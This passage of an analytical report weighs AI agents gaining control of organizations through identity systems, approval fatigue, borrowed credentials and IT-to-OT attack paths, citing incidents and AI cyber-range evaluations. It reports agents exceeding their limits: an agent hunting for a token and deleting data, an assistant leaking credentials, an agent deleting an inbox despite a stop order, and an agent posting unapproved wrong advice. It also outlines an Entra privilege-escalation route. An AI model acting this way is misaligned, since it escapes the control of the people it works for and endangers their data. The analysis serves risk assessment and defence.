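Early reports said that the attackers had used Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, to erase the company's devices. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) cited an unnamed source for this. Security Affairs' *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* relays a more detailed version that BleepingComputer got from another unnamed source. In that version, the attackers compromised an administrator's account, created a new Global Administrator (Entra's most powerful role), and sent the wipe command to nearly 80,000 devices between 5 and 8 a.m. UTC, or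 about 440 a minute.

The best official support comes from CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency. A week after the attack, it urged companies to secure Intune against "similar malicious activity that misuses legitimate endpoint management software" and credited Microsoft and Stryker with contributing to the alert, but it did not describe the wipe. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) refer only to the company's "internal Microsoft environment". Stryker first ruled out malware, then disclosed a malicious file that the intruder had used to run commands and hide. In June, Pomaranski and Human (2026) still called the use of Intune unconfirmed in *What the Stryker cyberattack teaches us*, a post for the security vendor ThreatLocker, though they add that the malicious file did not wipe the devices.

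The Intune theory is therefore probably right, but not fully confirmed. It explains how so many devices lost their data at once without self-spreading malware, and why some employees reported that their personal phones were wiped too. Researchers at the anti-ransomware company Halcyon, cited in TechTarget's *News brief*, said that such an attack would require the rights of an Intune administrator or a global administrator.

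The number of devices is also disputed. Handala claimed more than 200,000, and The Record's *FBI, CISA warn on Microsoft Intune risks after Iran-linked cyberattack on Stryker* repeats that figure as fact. Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, told investors that the attack wiped 40,000 laptops, according to Healthcare Dive. His figure is the most reliable because he was accountable to shareholders for it. It could be consistent with the 80,000 if the rest were phones and other devices.

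The wipe took perhaps three hours, but recovery took more than three weeks. Ordering, shipping and manufacturing did not fully return until the first week of April. Sales representatives took orders manually where they could, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that Britain's National Health Service set up an interim ordering system. Hospitals postponed some operations that needed personalized implants. Some employees said they couldn't sign in even to systems that still worked, because the codes they needed had been on their wiped phones.

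Stryker's sales grew 2.6% in the quarter, after growing at least 10% in every quarter of 2025. An analyst quoted by Healthcare Dive estimated that sales fell about $317 million short of forecasts. But Stryker (2026) told regulators in April that it expected no material effect on its full-year targets, and Lobo said he couldn't think of any business the company had lost for good.

The attackers' control seems to have ended quickly. Unit 42 found no unauthorized activity after March 11, according to Particle.news' *Stryker Identifies Malicious File in Cyberattack, Says Incident Is Contained*. On March 23, Stryker wrote that its teams had acted to regain access and remove the intruder, which suggests that the attack had locked Stryker's staff out of some systems for a time.

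Stryker reports no effect on its medical devices, its customers' systems or the products it hosts on Amazon's and Google's clouds. One hosted product, Vocera Ease, uses Entra ID for sign-in. Stryker doesn't specify whether it relied on the same Entra directory as the corporate network. If it did, a Global Administrator could probably have reached it too. Vocera Ease may have escaped damage only because the attackers didn't try to reach it, as with the public models at Hugging Face.

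### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent updates on what threats to look for. On July 19, 2024, it sent out an update that needed 21 inputs from software that supplied only 20. The software tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed by then, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines.

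Withdrawing the update didn't repair machines that could no longer start. Staff had to restart many of them by hand in a special mode and delete one file. If the disk was encrypted, they also had to find a recovery key. CrowdStrike reported about 97% of its Windows sensors back online after six days and 99% after ten. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights. Customers could already choose to delay new versions of the software, but that setting didn't cover this type of update. CrowdStrike later began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over them.

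The insurer Parametrix estimated that large US companies lost $5.4 billion, which scores about 66 on Stix and colleagues' damage scale. That is enough to count as Bounded loss of control, although nobody had gained control of anything. An attacker would have needed more than this channel to take over the machines, because the faulty file was data for the software to interpret, not a program. The accident does show that one supplier's update system can reach millions of machines in many organizations within about an hour, and that recovery can depend on people physically getting to each machine.

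### Agents inside the control plane

Software companies already sell AI agents for this kind of work. In March 2025, Microsoft announced one for Entra that looks for users and applications not covered by customers' sign-in rules, and one for Intune that ranks security flaws and speeds up Windows patches. Microsoft said an administrator would apply or approve the changes. This limits the agents only if an employee reads each recommendation with care, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt people will keep doing. There doesn't seem to be a public count of companies whose agents can change such settings without approval.

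Companies also need to administer the agents themselves, and a flaw in how Microsoft did this is the clearest example so far of a scope that failed. Microsoft's agent identity platform, still in preview, came with a new role called Agent ID Administrator. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, by Silverfort, the identity-security company that found the flaw, explains that the role was supposed to cover only agent-related objects, but anyone who held it could take over service principals unrelated to agents.

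NHIMG, a group that studies the identities of programs, describes the attack in three steps. The holder made itself the owner of a service principal, added a new secret to it, and signed in as that program. In Entra, the owner of a service principal can add the secrets that prove its identity, though companies often treat a change of owner as routine record-keeping. ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026) warns that the attacker could gain control of the whole tenant if the program taken over had high privileges.

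SC Media's *Microsoft patches Entra ID bug that let AI agents escalate privileges* reports that Silverfort found at least one highly privileged service principal in 99% of the customer tenants it analyzed. That percentage doesn't show how many tenants had given anyone the new role, which was probably far fewer. Despite the article's title, an ordinary AI agent could not have escalated its privileges this way without the role or the password of someone who had it.

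Silverfort reported the flaw on March 1, 2026, and Microsoft fixed it for all customers on April 9. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the fix blocks holders of the role from becoming owners of service principals that don't belong to agents. Silverfort found the flaw through research, not by investigating an attack. But Jacob Warner, an IT director quoted by SC Media, complained that Microsoft fixed it silently, which left companies to check their own logs for earlier misuse.

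The flaw weakens the skeptic's case because the grant itself was properly narrow. Even if an administrator had done everything right, reading Microsoft's description of the role, giving it to one agent and reviewing the grant every month, the agent's effective access could still have covered the whole tenant. However, Microsoft closed the route for every customer with a single change.

### Protecting the control plane

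Tiered administration is the standard way to keep intruders from reaching these systems from less sensitive ones. The top tier holds the identity provider and everything that can change it. Ordinary servers come next, and employees' laptops and phones are at the bottom. Top-tier administrators use separate accounts and never sign in to them on lower-tier machines, where an intruder might steal the credentials. In the reach calculation, this removes the rules that lead from an ordinary computer to the control plane.

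Deciding what belongs at the top is difficult. A device-management console belongs there if it manages the top administrators' laptops, and a virtual-machine manager does if it hosts the user directory. An agent that can run scripts through either one also belongs there, even if its assigned job is only to install printers.

A second defense, which CISA recommends for Intune, is to require another administrative account to approve sensitive actions such as wiping devices. With that rule in place, a single stolen Intune administrator account could not have erased Stryker's laptops. But the attackers reportedly created a new Global Administrator, and someone who can create accounts and choose the approvers can also supply the second approval. The rule therefore works best against an intruder who controls the device-management system but not the identity provider.

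A delay like the one Railway now applies to deletions would not have this weakness if no customer's administrator could shorten it. The reported wipe at Stryker took three hours, so even a one-day wait would have given the company time to cancel most of it. A delay would also give a thief an extra day with a stolen phone, but a company could apply the delay only to commands that cover more than, say, fifty devices.

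The remaining defenses are for when an intruder has already got in. Emergency accounts are exempt from the normal sign-in rules, and their credentials are locked in a safe, so that staff can still get in when everything else fails. But a hostile top administrator can delete them like any other account. Assured (2026) advises companies to design recovery methods that work even when the identity system is compromised. These include backups that no online account can erase and a way for staff to contact one another without company phones.

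The company that runs the service can also help a locked-out customer regain control. Microsoft's incident team led the investigation at Stryker, according to Security Affairs. A customer's Global Administrator has the highest role in that customer's tenant but no power over Microsoft. The provider would be unable to help only if the attacker controlled it too, which would also put other customers at risk.

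### Is this control or the power to disrupt?

Each of the attacks ended in a shutdown, partly because attackers lose control of the systems they destroy. Once Handala had wiped 40,000 laptops, it could no longer control them, and Stryker knew it had an intruder.

Shutting systems down can also give an attacker leverage, but only while the victim has no better option. *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage* (Topping, 2026) describes an engineer who cut off administrators' access to the industrial gas company's network in 2023 and demanded $750,000. He now faces 32 months in prison. MGM and Stryker had paper, telephones and outside specialists, and each was running again within weeks. A customer who depended on a single supplier whose systems were wiped would have been in a weaker position, as were the patients waiting for personalized implants.

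An intruder who controls the identity provider could also use that access more quietly, by reading executives' email, changing the account a supplier is paid into, or approving its own requests as somebody else. The agents at Hugging Face did this on a small scale when they forged a token and downloaded a user's private file. Quiet use is harder than wiping laptops, because the intruder has to understand how the business works and keep its changes looking normal to staff day after day.

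AI agents might differ most from the people in these cases in how much they could do with this access. A small criminal group can send one command to every device, but it can't read fifty thousand mailboxes or imitate a finance department, which a large number of agents might be able to do. No known incident has tested this. Running a company through its consoles would also require its employees to keep following instructions they had no reason to question.

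Control of these systems extends broadly within one organization and gives the holder real leverage for days or weeks. In the MGM and Stryker cases that control didn't last, partly because the attackers chose to be noticed. An intruder that stayed quiet might keep control longer, but would depend on nobody checking for it.

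## Will people give agents access that the rules withhold?

Most employees can't open their company's identity provider or device-management console, but every employee has some access that an agent lacks. Maria, the accountant at the booking company, could let the hotel agent use hers in three ways. She could approve its refund request without reading it, paste in her own billing password because the agent is stuck, or change a setting herself on its advice.

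The agent's written policy stays the same in all of these cases. But in the reach calculation, an approval or a borrowed password adds to the agent's starting access, and by giving advice, the agent can bring about changes it has no permission to make.

### Approving without reading

The best figures on approval come from coding agents, which by default stop and ask before they run certain commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. The two posts may not measure the same thing, so the difference isn't necessarily a trend.

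A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's own coding agents. Of these, 720 would have needed a person's permission. A second model reviewed those 720 and rejected seven. If the model was right each time, a perfectly careful person would still have approved 99% of the requests, so the better measure of care is how many of the seven a real person would have caught.

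To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 people for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the average rate, a person answering OpenAI's 720 requests would refuse about one of the seven bad ones and approve the other six.

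The testers had no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check. People may look harder when the damage would be theirs. But when Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, so developers who read code carefully don't seem to read requests much more carefully than others do.

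Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more without close review, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample wasn't representative, and a survey like this can't show causation.

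Experience also changes how people supervise. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic thinks they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This works for an agent that drifts slowly in the wrong direction, but it would not have saved PocketOS, where one command deleted everything within nine seconds.

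Some people set standing rules that let an agent act without asking for permission. By June 2026, around 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent. Trębacz and colleagues found a "sizable minority" inside OpenAI who allowed every command starting with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Someone who is impatient with a request for a single action can therefore end up granting standing access.

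Prompts can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information, for example because it displayed a short command that ran a long script. Even a fresh and attentive user could have approved such a command.

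### Warnings and sign-in prompts

Researchers have already seen similar behavior with security warnings. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research in which people paid limited attention to Android permission requests and understood them poorly, and repeated exposure to warnings reduced their attention further. The design of a warning also matters. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that people clicked past about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only about a quarter of its warnings about malware and phishing.

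Uber's breach in September 2022 shows how much access a single approval can lead to. An intruder who had a contractor's password kept trying to sign in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one. Uber said the intruder then got into several other employees' accounts and gained elevated permissions in a number of its internal tools.

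Repeated attempts favored Anthropic's monitors earlier, but here they favor the intruder. Someone who refuses 95% of requests, deciding each one independently, has about a 64% chance of accepting at least one of twenty. Real people don't decide each request independently, and many would report the requests long before the twentieth. Companies can also change the prompt, as Microsoft and others have done by making people type in a number shown on the sign-in screen, which someone who didn't start the sign-in wouldn't see.

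### Lending a credential

In Anthropic's analysis, 12% of the times Claude Code stopped on its own, it was asking for missing credentials, tokens or access. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping, and Anthropic doesn't report how often users granted these requests. The PocketOS agent should have asked for access instead of searching for a token. But the person who answers such a request usually wants the task finished and may not know why an administrator withheld the access.

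TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports two cases described by NordLayer, which sells network security products. In the first, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a file containing an access token for the code repository, but the file also held production passwords and credentials for an internal human resources system and a business intelligence service. The assistant read the entire file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an outside AI service. When it worked in a copy of the project without the file, it collected all the settings stored in the computer's environment and exposed more passwords. It then admitted the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

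In that case, someone decided to lend the assistant one token, but the file also contained other credentials, including a production password that nobody had decided to share.

In the second case, an employee lent access deliberately. The employee wanted an assistant to fetch pages from the company's documentation platform, but the official connection seemed to block them. The employee asked whether creating an API token (a credential that lets a program use the service) would provide another way in, and it did. Such a token often carries the rights of the person who creates it, so the assistant could probably have read far more than the pages the employee wanted. The platform's logs would probably also record the reading under the employee's name, making the agent's part harder to trace.

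TechRadar doesn't name either company, and NordLayer found both cases with a product it sells for this purpose. Two examples chosen by a vendor show that such loans happen but not how often.

People sometimes give agents much more than a token. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, gave an experimental agent control of her personal computer. Yan (2026) reports in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that Yue had told the agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her request to confirm was only an instruction to the model, and no checkpoint enforced it.

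### Acting on an agent's advice

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyze it, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong. Futurism reports that another employee followed it, and for almost two hours engineers without authorization could see large amounts of sensitive company and user data. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives the time as over two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that "no user data was mishandled".

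Meta's spokesperson defended the agent by stressing that it had only answered a question and that the employee knew the answer came from a bot. The same facts show that limiting the agent's access would have achieved little, because the employee's own permissions were enough to expose the data even if the agent had no access to it. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, made the same point to ITPro.

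The incident is weaker evidence about takeover. The exposure benefited other engineers, not the agent, there is no sign that the agent intended it, and Meta ended it the same day. Employees can also make only the changes that their own access allows, so an agent can't do much to the identity provider by advising an ordinary accountant, though it could by advising one of the provider's administrators.

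### Could an agent argue its way in?

Persuasion has not been needed so far. The testers approved dangerous commands without hearing an argument for them, and the Meta employee was looking for help. Persuasion would matter most when people would otherwise refuse.

The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group instead chatted with an AI model about something neutral. The human persuaders included debating champions who had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000.

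| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | How much more AI achieved (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. The models did no better than the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held them to human length and speed. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

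In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a fundraising firm. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

A request for access should be harder to win than a request for a donation. An employee who lends a password may have to explain it to an employer, whereas giving 20 pence to a well-known charity breaks no rule. The employee can also ask a colleague or check the policy. The people in the experiments were paid volunteers talking with strangers about matters on which reasonable people differ, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that higher stakes may change the result. They also instructed the models to persuade, which hardly any employer would do.

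Other differences make it easier to persuade someone to grant access. At a follow-up five to ten months later, most of the effect on opinions had disappeared and the effect on donations was no longer detectable, but a person has to share a password only once. An agent at work also usually knows more about its task than its supervisor does, so the supervisor may have no quick way to check its reasons, and employees are used to agreeing to its requests.

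The experiments show that current models can change people's small decisions through text, but they don't measure how often people would give an agent access it isn't allowed to have. A company could measure this by giving agents tasks that need a restricted credential and counting how often employees lend it, both when the agent argues for it and when it doesn't. No published study appears to have done this.

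### When people refuse

The same sources contain evidence that people do enforce some limits. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes, in ordinary language, work the agent has not yet started, and users lose little by rejecting it. Some of these rejections are presumably about taste, not safety.

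People are also more careful with more dangerous actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 36% of developers often approved access to the internet or outside services without close review, but only 21% did so for secrets and other sensitive files. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, likewise found firmer limits around sensitive data, privileged access and destructive actions. These kinds of access matter most for control of an organization. But 21% is still a large share, and in most companies an agent can ask more than one employee for approval.

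A second reviewer helps if that person checks the change carefully. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents required extra human review for high-risk changes. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's runs, a software maintainer rejected malicious code that an agent had submitted. But maintainers expect bad code from strangers, and an employee who has worked with the same agent for months probably doesn't expect it from that agent.

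A second inattentive reviewer adds little protection. If each reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and their mistakes are independent, together they catch about 25%. If the second assumes that the first has already checked, they catch fewer. A second reviewer helps more if they see few requests, have time to read them and don't need the task finished soon.

### What risk-tiered prompts change

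Risk-tiered prompts sort an agent's actions by the harm they could do. The hotel agent might read invoices without asking, need Maria's approval for a refund, and have no way to change the account that refunds are paid from. Anthropic similarly lets Claude Code read files and edit the project it is working on without a check, since developers can review and undo those edits. Nearly everything else needs a check, now mostly by a second model instead of a person.

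The obvious benefit is that people see fewer prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and concludes that sending every action to that reviewer can be less safe than sending only some. This result was calculated from scored data, without human subjects. In Anthropic's experiment, even testers near the start of a session approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, which suggests that rest alone would help only modestly.

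Fewer prompts didn't make people safer in Yan's study either. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved or blocked each action individually. Others first set separate rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in this group.

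They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. People approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yan's figures imply that about 60% of the overreach got through under these rules, compared with about 40% when people approved each action. Eighteen prompts are too few to exhaust anyone, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Many of the actions may have looked reasonable.

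Tiers probably help more when they change what the prompt contains and who answers it. A prompt that reads "delete the customer database and its backups" is easier to refuse than one that shows a line of code. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who inspected the changes in an agent's code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets, perhaps because they had something concrete to check. If only a few requests reach the top tier, it is more practical for a company to send them to somebody outside the task.

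The sorting can also go wrong. No one reviews an action that the software places in the bottom tier, or a chain of such actions. The office agent with four harmless permissions could have edited the report's layout and run it without asking anyone for approval.

Tiers also govern only the agent's own actions. They wouldn't have stopped the employee who created a token for the documentation platform, or the one at Meta who followed the wrong advice, because both used their own access. To catch such actions, a company would have to require a second approval for employees' sensitive changes, whether or not an agent suggested them.

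## Does access to office computers reach physical machinery?

Maria could lend the hotel agent access only to files, accounts or payments. A water company has both office systems and pumps, and skeptics hold that access to the office systems does not extend to the pumps. Engineers call the office side information technology (IT), which handles data, and the machinery side operational technology (OT), which runs physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and production lines.

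### The layers between an office and a pump

Many industrial sites follow the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into numbered levels. At a waterworks, Level 0 is the pumps, valves and pressure sensors. Level 1 is the controllers, small rugged computers that read the sensors and switch the pumps on and off. At Level 2, operators watch the process on screens and send commands through supervisory software called SCADA. Level 3 serves the whole site and includes a database of past readings (the historian) and the workstations where engineers write the controllers' programs. Email and billing run on the office network, at Level 4. A well-designed site has a buffer zone between Levels 3 and 4, where a connection from the office ends and a separate one continues to the plant.

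An intruder who starts on an accountant's laptop would therefore need to get into a machine in the buffer, then into one at Level 3, and then find a way to command a controller. The last step is often the easiest, because many controllers accept commands from any computer that can reach them and uses the right protocol.

Some traffic has to cross the boundary between the office and plant networks. Managers need production figures, so the data historian sends copies to the office. A pump's manufacturer may sign in from outside to maintain it. Some companies also let staff use one account on both networks, so whoever controls the office identity provider may be able to sign in to plant systems.

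Plant software can run on virtual machines, and an intruder who controls their host can stop the software without sending a command to any controller. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, which covers a report by the industrial security company Dragos, notes that disruption often came through these hosts or through servers that ran historian and engineering functions.

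A safety instrumented system is meant to work even if the ordinary controls fail. It has its own sensors and controller, and it shuts the process down if pressure or temperature passes a limit. Plants also use protections that contain no computer, such as spring-loaded relief valves that open when the pressure rises too far. Together, these protections make it hard to blow up a plant through its computers. They don't prevent a stoppage, because safety systems work by shutting the process down.

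### What attacks have done to machinery

People, not AI agents, carried out the attacks in the table. The figures come mainly from Colonial's testimony to the US Senate, Norsk Hydro's public statements, US government documents, the Ukrainian grid operator and Poland's national response team.

| Attack | Effect on the machinery | How long | How service returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Plants that shape aluminum fell to about half of normal output | Weeks | Manual work, then restored backups |
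| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | The company shut 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline | Five days until the restart began | Staff restarted it after checks; one section ran by hand for a while |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers | One to six hours | Crews closed breakers by hand |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Malware cut power to part of Kyiv | About an hour | Staff restored power by hand |
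| Triton, 2017 | A safety system shut down a petrochemical plant twice | Unclear | Unclear |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | At least 30 sites lost remote control | Generation never stopped | Not needed for generation |
| Polish heating plant, 2025 | A steam turbine and the water treatment system stopped | A short outage | Factory resets and backups |

The attacks on Norsk Hydro and Colonial stayed in IT systems but led to physical disruption. Ransomware spread through Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum company, in March 2019. Its smelters kept running with more manual work, but several plants that shape aluminum to customers' orders lost their connection to production systems and had to stop for a time. Hydro refused to pay the ransom and put the eventual cost of the attack at around 800 million kroner, or roughly $90 million.

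The intruders at Colonial got in through an old remote-access account that required no second sign-in step. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told the Senate that an employee found the ransom note shortly before 5 a.m. on May 7, 2021, and that staff had shut down the entire pipeline by 6:10. They wanted to keep the malware from spreading to the control systems. Investigators found no sign that it had spread there, but Colonial couldn't rule that out in time to keep pumping. The pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and thousands of filling stations ran dry as drivers rushed to fill their tanks. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

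### When intruders operate or disable the equipment

In Ukraine in 2015, intruders spent months in the office networks of three electricity distributors and stole the credentials that staff used to connect to the control systems. On December 23 they opened breakers at about 30 substations while some operators watched the cursor move on their own screens. They also overwrote the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so staff could not close the breakers remotely. Two months later, the US government reported that the companies were still running under constraints. A year after the first attack, malware opened breakers at a substation near Kyiv by sending commands in the grid's own protocols, without anyone operating the control screens. Dragos later concluded that the intruders had also tried and failed to disable protective equipment there.

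The malware in the Triton attack was designed to reprogram the independent safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, where someone had left a physical key in the position that allowed changes. According to a 2021 US indictment, unsealed in 2022, the malware caused a fault, and the controllers responded by shutting the plant down. The controllers failed safely, but the intruders had reached a system that engineers meant to keep inaccessible.

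The most fully described case is the December 29, 2025 attacks on Polish energy sites. CERT Polska, the national response team, reports in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that each wind or solar farm had a firewall that accepted sign-ins from the internet without two-factor authentication. Much of the equipment behind it still had default passwords. The intruder loaded corrupted software onto many of the units that connect the farms to the grid operator, and deleted the files on others. Where an operator's computer had a non-default password, the intruder failed to guess it and left that computer undamaged. The farms kept generating electricity, and CERT Polska calculates that losing all 30 would not have destabilized the grid.

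At a larger heating plant, which serves nearly half a million customers, an intruder with top-level accounts in the Windows directory used its mechanism for distributing settings to send data-wiping malware to the plant's computers. Security software on the computers blocked the malware. The intruder had looked closely at systems with "scada" in their names, but this was still an attack on IT, and nobody knows whether the heat would have stayed on if it had succeeded.

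CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs how the same attacker got into a smaller heating plant that serves 50,000 residents:

1. The firewall at a wind farm gave the intruder access to the farm's network.
2. A cellular router there was connected to a private mobile network that the grid operator managed.
3. That network allowed any device to contact any other, so the intruder scanned it and found a controller at the heating plant.
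4. The controller had its default administrator password and a connection to the plant's machinery.

The grid operator had required the farm to send control traffic over a serial link, which is hard to attack through. But it had set no rules for the router's administration page, which was open to the farm's compromised network, so the intruder did not need an office computer at the heating plant.

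The intruder spent a week exploring the plant, then switched several controllers to "stop" and locked them with a password. Staff began restoring the controllers about two hours after the intruder started work that morning and almost three hours before the intruder left. They reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the programs from backups. No customer lost heat or power. Staff first suspected a contractor's mistake, and CERT Polska opened an investigation only because it knew of the other attacks that day.

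CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attribute the activity to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026). Later attacks disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states over six months, causing pressure loss and flooding, and knocked a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI.

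### Has anyone kept control against the operator's will?

No intruder in these cases kept lasting control of machinery while its operator was trying to take it back. The locked controllers in Poland came closest, and staff had them working again the same day. In Ukraine, the intruders kept operators from using their own screens, but crews could drive to the substations. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an attack on an Israeli food plant in which the intruder changed the central controller's credentials and locked the operators out of managing the system. This was a similar lockout, and it gave the intruder no way to stop someone at the controller itself from taking it back.

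Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010, lasted longer than any of them. It recorded normal sensor readings and played them back to operators while it changed the centrifuges' speed. Outside analysts estimate that it wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. But nobody at the plant knew about it, so it never had to survive an effort to remove it.

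Operators of physical equipment, unlike those of a cloud service, can have someone on site unplug the network cable, reset a controller or turn a valve by hand. These options are most limited at unmanned sites, such as the Polish substations, which staff normally manage remotely.

### How often do OT intrusions begin in IT?

Published figures vary widely, partly because they count different things. TXOne Networks' *2026 Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report* (2026) gives 96%, based on a survey of 200 executives. TXOne sells industrial security products and ran the survey with the consultancy Frost & Sullivan. CPO Magazine's *When IT Becomes the Threat* cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization. The article's headline links 58% of all breaches to IT, but its text says that 58% of respondents named IT compromise as a leading way in, which is not a share of incidents.

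SANS's newer survey, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), classifies incidents differently. Of the 330 professionals who responded, 22% (about 73) had an OT security incident in the past year. Half of the incidents involved unauthorized access from outside, often through third-party remote maintenance, according to OPSWAT (2025), which sponsored the survey. Some of these connections reach the plant without passing through the office network. The Polish firewalls would be hard to classify, because they were the internet gateway for sites that had little besides machinery.

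Even an exact figure would answer the wrong question for the skeptic, who wants to know how often an intruder in the office gets to the machinery. That share depends on the number of intrusions on each side:

share of IT intrusions that reach OT = (share of OT intrusions that began in IT × number of OT intrusions) ÷ number of IT intrusions

Suppose intruders break into 1,000 office networks and 20 plants in a year. If 96% of the plant intrusions began in an office, about 19 of the 1,000 office intrusions reached machinery, or 2%. If there were 200 plant intrusions instead, the share would be 19%. Nobody has a reliable count of plant intrusions. Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026* estimates that fewer than 10% of OT networks have meaningful monitoring, and 30% of the company's response cases in 2025 began when somebody noticed something seemed wrong. Dragos sells monitoring, so it benefits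 if the gap looks large. But the Polish plant that blamed a contractor shows how an intrusion can go uncounted.

Of the incidents reported in the SANS survey, 40% disrupted operations, 8% posed a risk to safety or reliability, and 19% took more than a month to fix.

### What AI models have done on industrial test ranges

The UK's AISI also has a simulated industrial network called Cooling Tower, which takes seven steps to attack, according to *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model could not complete the attack. The model got stuck on the IT sections, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version was the first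 model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be from about 10% to 60%.

AISI's early ranges are small, have no defenders and give the model its first foothold. AISI doesn't seem to have published a later result for Cooling Tower, but its newest test is relevant to the part where models got stuck. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes this test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no industrial equipment and no planted route for the attacker. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network's research domain in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run for the newer Astra model took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

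Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no people or AI systems responding to alerts, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach internal services more easily than AISI intended. The result suggests that an industrial site's office network will be much less of an obstacle to a current model than it was in April, at least when nobody is responding to alerts.

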